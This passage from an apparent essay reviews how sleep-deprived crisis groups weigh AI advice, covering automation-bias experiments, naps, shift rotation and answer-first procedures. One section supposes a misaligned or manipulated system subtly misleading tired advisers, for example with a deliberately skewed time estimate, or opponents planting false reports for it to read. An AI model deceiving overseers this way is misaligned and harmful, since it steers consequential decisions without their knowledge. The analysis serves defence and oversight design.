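| Task | Switched to the AIs' majority answer: all three agreed | Switched: one AI dissented | Kept a correct answer against a wrong majority: all three agreed | Kept it: one AI dissented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 84% | 44% | 21% | 60% |
| Reoffending | 56% | 28% | 42% | 75% |
| Dating | 63% | 35% | 32% | 65% |

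On the income question, people who were right at first gave up their answer about four times in five when all three AIs were wrong together. A single dissenting AI made them much more likely to keep it. The researchers did not decide when the AIs would disagree, so the cases with a dissenting AI may also have differed in difficulty from those without one. With five AIs, a three-to-two split did not clearly improve accuracy, perhaps because the disagreement confused people.

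Agreement is good evidence only if the sources reached their answers separately. Three agencies may have bought systems that run on the same language model, or fed three different systems the same intercepted message. A tired group could then count one error three times. Agencies also have reasons to hide which systems and sources they use, so the group may not find out that the answers have a common origin.

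### More options, or only the machine's options?

Berkoff hoped that AI would show leaders alternatives and consequences they might otherwise miss. In a thesis, Berkoff tried out the idea by reworking decisions from the Cuban missile crisis and the 1973 war as if an AI system had been available, and concluded that it would have helped. This is weak evidence because Berkoff also decided how good the imagined system's advice would be.

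Research on sleep loss gives a better reason to hope that a machine would help. In Harrison and Horne's study, sleep-deprived players kept repeating old decisions in a changing business game, but did as well as usual on a test of critical reasoning. If sleep loss affects advisers in the same way, they will find it harder to think of options than to judge them. A machine could suggest options when the group has stopped producing them, and the members might still be able to assess them properly.

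The list could limit what the group discusses. Hurried groups tend to settle on early information, and five neatly described options at the start of a meeting would be hard to ignore. The members might spend an hour choosing among them and never propose a sixth, even if all five would work only if the opponent was willing to bargain.

Both effects are plausible, and which is stronger probably depends on when the group sees the list. An experiment could test this by giving some tired groups the machine's options at the start of the meeting and giving others the same options after they had written down their own.

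### Could a harmful source take advantage of fatigue?

The machine errors discussed so far have been accidents. But a system could be *misaligned*, meaning that it pursues an aim its users did not intend, or an opponent could *manipulate* it, for example by planting false reports where it will read them. Either would have a good opportunity to influence a group late in a crisis, when the source has given many correct answers, the members are short of sleep, and a deadline may leave only hours for a reply. Even among rested students in the Berlin life-support experiment, nearly half followed the aid's one wrong diagnosis after a long run of correct ones.

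The source could mislead the group without telling an obvious lie. An estimate 30 hours too long might go unnoticed among others that were roughly right, yet lead the group to think it could safely wait another day.

Several steps in this argument lack evidence:

- Laboratory studies show that sleep loss harms attention, but they have not measured how much less accurate ministers' estimates become over ten days. The doubled variance in the example is an assumption.
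- The same Berlin students checked the aid *more* carefully after a night awake, so tired people do not always check less. Many short nights might have a different effect.
- The finding that sleepless people give advice more weight comes from an experiment with human advisers, not a language model.
- The errors that Laban and colleagues found in long conversations were erratic. They are no evidence that a system would recognize when its users were tired and choose that moment to mislead them.

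Concern about manipulation depends on fewer untested assumptions than concern about misalignment. An opponent knows that the crisis is in its tenth day and can time a false report for when the group is tired, so the machine does not need to detect fatigue or have an aim of its own.

Kahn and colleagues cite the *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, which nearly sixty countries had endorsed by October 2024. Under the declaration, states should train those who use military AI, or approve its use, to understand its limits and so reduce automation bias. A minister who only reads a summary of the machine's assessment may be in neither group, and so may never receive the training.

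## What keeps a tired group checking?

Training does little for a minister who doubts the AI's summary but is too tired to check it. Her group could also let members sleep, rotate them, postpone the decision, or change when and how they see the AI's advice. Experimenters have tested the effects of sleep on sleep-deprived people. The main experiments on how to present AI advice tested people working alone and did not deprive them of sleep, so they don't show whether the same methods would help a tired group.

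### Sleep, naps and stimulants

A short nap between meetings is probably worthwhile, but it restores speed before accuracy. Colleagues who judge only by how alert someone looks will therefore call that person back too soon. The nap should also end well before the meeting so that the grogginess can wear off.

A group can protect an adviser's sleep by agreeing to wake them only for events on a set list. The group is then without that adviser for a third of the day. Ambitious advisers may also refuse to leave if they expect colleagues to decide without them, and holding the main meeting at a fixed hour would reassure them.

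George proposed that doctors watch leaders for exhaustion from overwork and poor sleep, and advise them on sleeping pills and amphetamines. He did not assess how these drugs affect judgment.

A stimulant such as caffeine may restore alertness without restoring judgment. Whitney and colleagues' genetic comparison suggested that alertness and flexible thinking have partly separate causes. If so, a drug that prevents lapses of attention might not help people abandon a failed plan. This inference rests on one small study. To test it, researchers would have to give tired people the drug and then change the rules of a task, because faster reactions alone would not show that people can adapt. Stimulants can also delay the next sleep and may hide from colleagues the signs that an adviser needs rest.

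### Rotating people

To find remedies, the US Defense Department's research agency sponsored a review by Howard Shapiro and Marcia Gilbert (1975), *Crisis Management: Psychological and Sociological Factors in Decision Making*, which condensed more than a hundred studies into 81 propositions. Shapiro and Gilbert treated a proposition as established if at least two sound studies supported it and it had either been studied in real decisions or seemed "intuitively applicable" to them. The last condition is loose, because a laboratory result can seem applicable to cabinet decisions and still not hold there.

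Some researchers accepted, among other findings, that people consider fewer alternatives when they feel more time pressure, and that established groups do better than ones put together for the occasion. These researchers thought nobody had yet found the point at which stress starts to do harm.

For fatigue, Shapiro and Gilbert suggested rotating crisis managers on overlapping shifts. Each replacement arrives well before the person they relieve leaves, and members start and finish at different times, so the group is never all exhausted or all new. They presented this as a sensible extension of the research and cited no trial of it. Research on sleepless soldiers and radio pairs shows how tired teams fail, but not which kind of shift prevents those failures.

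When members rotate out, the group loses knowledge that nobody wrote down, such as why it dropped an option or which ambassador tends to exaggerate. It can also lose the kind of coordination that tired airline crews gained by working together. A newcomer may waste an hour reopening a settled question, although some settled questions should be reopened.

Overlapping shifts leave time for a proper handover. Tired people may not volunteer what they know, so the person arriving should ask questions instead of waiting for a briefing. It helps to ask, for example, where each important report came from, what the group has assumed without checking, and what would change its mind.

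### Slowing events and running the meeting

Shapiro and Gilbert's first recommendation was to extend the time for the decision. They argued that in many crises, perhaps most, the deadline is not fixed. A government can gain time by noticing the crisis earlier, and they wanted a standing staff to watch for one, even if it raised some false alarms. A government can also choose a first step that leaves other options open, as Kennedy did with the blockade of Cuba.

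Delay also has drawbacks, as it did in October 1962, and extra days tire the group. More time helps most if members use some of it to sleep and some to develop different options. Shapiro and Gilbert reported that disagreement about options leads to more creative proposals, while personal conflict makes it harder to reach a solution.

They also wanted the standing staff to support the leaders during a crisis. This would make rotation easier, because replacements would already know the procedures and one another. But George repeated Janis's warning about groupthink, so a permanent staff would need some outsiders.

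Prepared plans save tired people from inventing options. But a detailed plan rarely fits the actual crisis, and a general one gives little guidance. Shapiro and Gilbert's compromise was a plan with several options and the reasoning behind each. George also warned that hurried officials may apply a plan without adapting it, especially when secrecy has kept other departments from criticizing it.

George's own 1986 proposals were about how a leader manages advice. George wanted someone to act as custodian of the process, finding tasks the group had skipped and correcting the omissions before the leader chose. A leader could also draw on disagreement between departments, provided their rivalry did not take over. George also wanted new leaders to rehearse crises so they would not have to learn during their first real one.

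He doubted the popular remedy of appointing a devil's advocate, a member who argues against whatever the group prefers. Recent American experience with it had been discouraging, and he thought real groups treat dissenters in more complicated ways than laboratory groups do. He also didn't expect any single procedure to suit every leader. For example, a leader who fears depending on advisers may overcorrect and ignore good advice.

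These proposals rest mainly on case histories and organizational research. George himself judged that repeated reorganizations of foreign policymaking had brought only marginal and uneven improvements. The custodian seems the most useful for a tired group, because it gives one person the job of noticing when checks are missing, though that person would have to be among the best rested.

### When should people see the machine's answer?

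A group can let its members see an AI's answer at once, or ask them to write down their own first. In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2023) tested both methods on 316 people recruited online. Participants used lists of rules to choose medicines for imaginary sick aliens. The best medicine scored 1, a second-best one 0.5 and a wrong one 0. The AI recommended the best medicine about 60 per cent of the time, and the rest of its recommendations were split evenly between second-best and wrong ones.

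Half the participants had an on-screen timer with a suggested but unenforced limit of one minute per puzzle. The last two columns show how often people gave the AI's recommended answer when it was second-best or wrong.

| Help | Score, no timer | Score, timer | Seconds, no timer | Seconds, timer | Followed faulty advice, no timer | Followed it, timer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.66 | 0.51 | 86 | 44 | – | – |
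| AI's answer first | 0.77 | 0.74 | 76 | 41 | 41% | 59% |
| Own answer first | 0.79 | 0.76 | 79 | 55 | 36% | 44% |

When timed, people who saw the AI's answer before giving their own followed faulty advice more often than people who answered first, but they saved 14 seconds per puzzle and scored about as well. They also adopted the AI's good answers, and half of its faulty answers still earned half marks. Seeing the AI's answer first is therefore reasonable for sorting hundreds of routine messages, but a worse choice when one wrong answer could start a war.

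In an earlier experiment by the same team, 159 people alternated between timed and untimed periods, and the timer did not significantly increase their reliance on faulty advice. One reason may be that people kept hurrying after a timed period ended, much as Kelly and McGrath's groups kept their original pace.

In an exploratory analysis of the hard, timed puzzles, people who often followed faulty advice scored 70 per cent when they had to answer before seeing the AI's answer, and 55 per cent when they saw the AI's answer first. The rest did about as well either way. The habit of following faulty advice was stable from one half of the session to the next, but personality questionnaires hardly predicted it. A government could therefore use George's rehearsals to find out which advisers have the habit, although a habit measured in rested people might change after a week of short nights.

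### Does extra time loosen the machine's hold?

Rastogi and colleagues (2020), in *Deciding Fast and Slow*, examined whether people reject an AI's wrong answer more often when they have longer to think. They asked 47 people to predict whether students would pass a course, with the AI's prediction in view from the start. The researchers secretly reversed a correct prediction on eight questions. Participants rejected these false answers 48 per cent of the time with 10 seconds to decide and 67 per cent with 25.

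The effect of extra time probably depends on which answer comes first, the AI's or the person's own. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues, 2025) cites Rastogi's experiment alongside one by Cao and colleagues, in which more time made people more, not less, likely to accept the AI's advice. Rastogi's participants saw the AI's answer first, while Cao's gave their own answer first. In both experiments, extra time helped people move away from the first answer. A group that wants independent judgments should therefore ask for them before showing the AI's answer, then allow enough time for members to change their minds.

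Rastogi and colleagues' second experiment, with 479 people, was less encouraging about the value of extra time alone. Some participants got 25 seconds when the AI was unsure and 10 when it was confident. The table covers questions that the AI was unsure about and got wrong.

| Condition | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| No AI, 25 seconds | 61.8% |
| AI, 17.5 seconds for every question | 36.4% |
| AI, 25 seconds | 37.5% |
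| AI, 25 seconds and a label showing its low confidence | 43.8% |

Extra time made almost no difference unless people also saw a label showing that the AI was unsure. Nobody received the label without extra time, so it is unclear from this experiment whether the label alone would have been enough. Even with both, people did much worse than those who never saw the AI's answer. This suggests that crisis groups should be told how uncertain an assessment is, and that some members should work without seeing it.

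### What doctors did with a recommendation

Mastrianni and colleagues tested 35 surgeons, emergency doctors and other clinicians in a more realistic emergency. The clinicians heard reports on 12 simulated injured patients and had to decide quickly whether each needed a blood transfusion or brain surgery. In some cases they had no AI help. In others, a display collected the important facts as they came in, and in some of these it also added recommendations at the end. A quarter of the recommendations were wrong.

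The odds of a correct decision were 1.8 times as high with facts and recommendations as with no help. Facts alone did not clearly improve the odds, but the difference between the two kinds of help could be due to chance.

The recommendations may have helped less than the main result suggests. Many clinicians had already decided before the recommendations appeared. Of the final answers given before that point, 64 per cent were correct in the cases with recommendations and 55 per cent in those with facts alone, although the displays had worked in the same way until then. The 64 per cent figure excludes early answers that clinicians later corrected, which would raise it somewhat, but few clinicians made such corrections. Whether the recommendation was right or wrong also made no detectable difference to accuracy.

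Bad advice seems to have done less harm because it arrived late. Clinicians saw a wrong recommendation in 71 decisions and switched to a wrong answer in only two. But some worried that overruling the system would make colleagues distrust them or get them into legal trouble. A minister might similarly worry about leaving a written record of rejecting the machine's advice.

### Making people answer first

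Asking for a first answer is a *cognitive forcing function*, a step that makes people stop and think. According to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), the idea comes from medicine and aviation, where professionals use checklists and pauses before a diagnosis. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three such designs and found that people followed wrong AI advice less often with these designs than when the AI only explained its answers. People liked the most effective designs least.

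That is a serious drawback for a tired group. Communications of the ACM's *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think* reports an analysis of more than a hundred studies in which people generally preferred to avoid mental effort, and a night without sleep makes effort even less welcome. Buçinca and colleagues also found that the designs helped people who enjoy thinking more than those who don't. Exhausted advisers may write down any answer just to see the machine's. A chair could prevent some of this by asking each member to read out an estimate and one reason for it.

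The closest test on sleep-deprived people, the Berlin life-support experiment, had no unwarned comparison group, so it cannot show how much the warning helped.

Making people think first can also lead them to reject good advice. For a question with two possible answers, Rastogi and colleagues' model of accuracy amounts to this:

share correct = (share of right advice followed × share of advice that is right) + (share of wrong advice rejected × share of advice that is wrong)

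Suppose a prompt reduces the share of wrong advice that people follow from 70 to 40 per cent, but also reduces the share of right advice they follow from 95 to 85 per cent. If the machine is right 60 per cent of the time, the group's accuracy rises from 69 to 75 per cent. If the machine is right 90 per cent of the time, the group's accuracy falls from 88.5 to 82.5 per cent. With these invented figures, the prompt improves accuracy only if the machine is right less than 75 per cent of the time. A group might still use the prompt with a more accurate machine, because this calculation gives a needless war and a needless delay equal weight.

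### An illustration: eight advisers over four days

The following schedule for eight advisers, labelled A to H, is an untested illustration. Each adviser works 13 hours a day and spends eight in bed. Shifts overlap as Shapiro and Gilbert suggested, and at least two people are always on duty.

| Adviser | On duty | In bed | Hours since getting up at 18:00 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 06:00–19:00 | 21:00–05:00 | 13 |
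| B | 07:00–20:00 | 22:00–06:00 | 12 |
| C | 08:00–21:00 | 23:00–07:00 | 11 |
| D | 10:00–23:00 | 01:00–09:00 | 9 |
| E | 12:00–01:00 | 03:00–11:00 | 7 |
| F | 14:00–03:00 | 05:00–13:00 | 5 |
| G | 17:00–06:00 | 08:00–16:00 | 2 |
| H | 18:00–07:00 | 09:00–17:00 | 1 |

All eight meet at 18:00, when the body clock helps people stay alert. On day 1 they agree on what they know and list options. On day 2 separate pairs develop the options, and on day 3 the pairs criticize one another's work. The group makes its recommendation on day 4. Members write down their own estimates before each meeting, and the chair hands out the machine's assessment only after they have done so.

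At night, G and H let the machine sort incoming messages because speed matters more at that stage. At six in the morning, A, who has just slept, checks the sources of anything important with H before anyone passes it on.

The first night is the weakest point. If everyone got up at seven on day 1 and H could not sleep that afternoon, H would have been awake for 24 hours by the end of the shift, the same length of time as the sleep-deprived students in Häusser and colleagues' study. G and H should therefore wake a colleague that night before accepting any assessment that calls for action.

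Van Dongen and colleagues' threshold of 15.8 waking hours a day gives a rough idea of the benefit. Over four days, advisers who sleep for all eight hours spend less than one hour awake beyond that threshold. If H sleeps for only six because daylight and the body clock interfere, H's total is about nine hours. If the whole group instead slept five hours a night, each member's total would be about 13 hours.

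A president cannot easily be unavailable for 11 hours a day. Shapiro and Gilbert also suggested predicting when such people will be needed and letting them rest in between, which the fixed evening meeting makes easier. The advisers lose a lot of contact with one another. A and H are on duty together for only two hours a day, and all eight for only one, or four hours over four days. They have to rely on handovers and notes for most of their shared knowledge.
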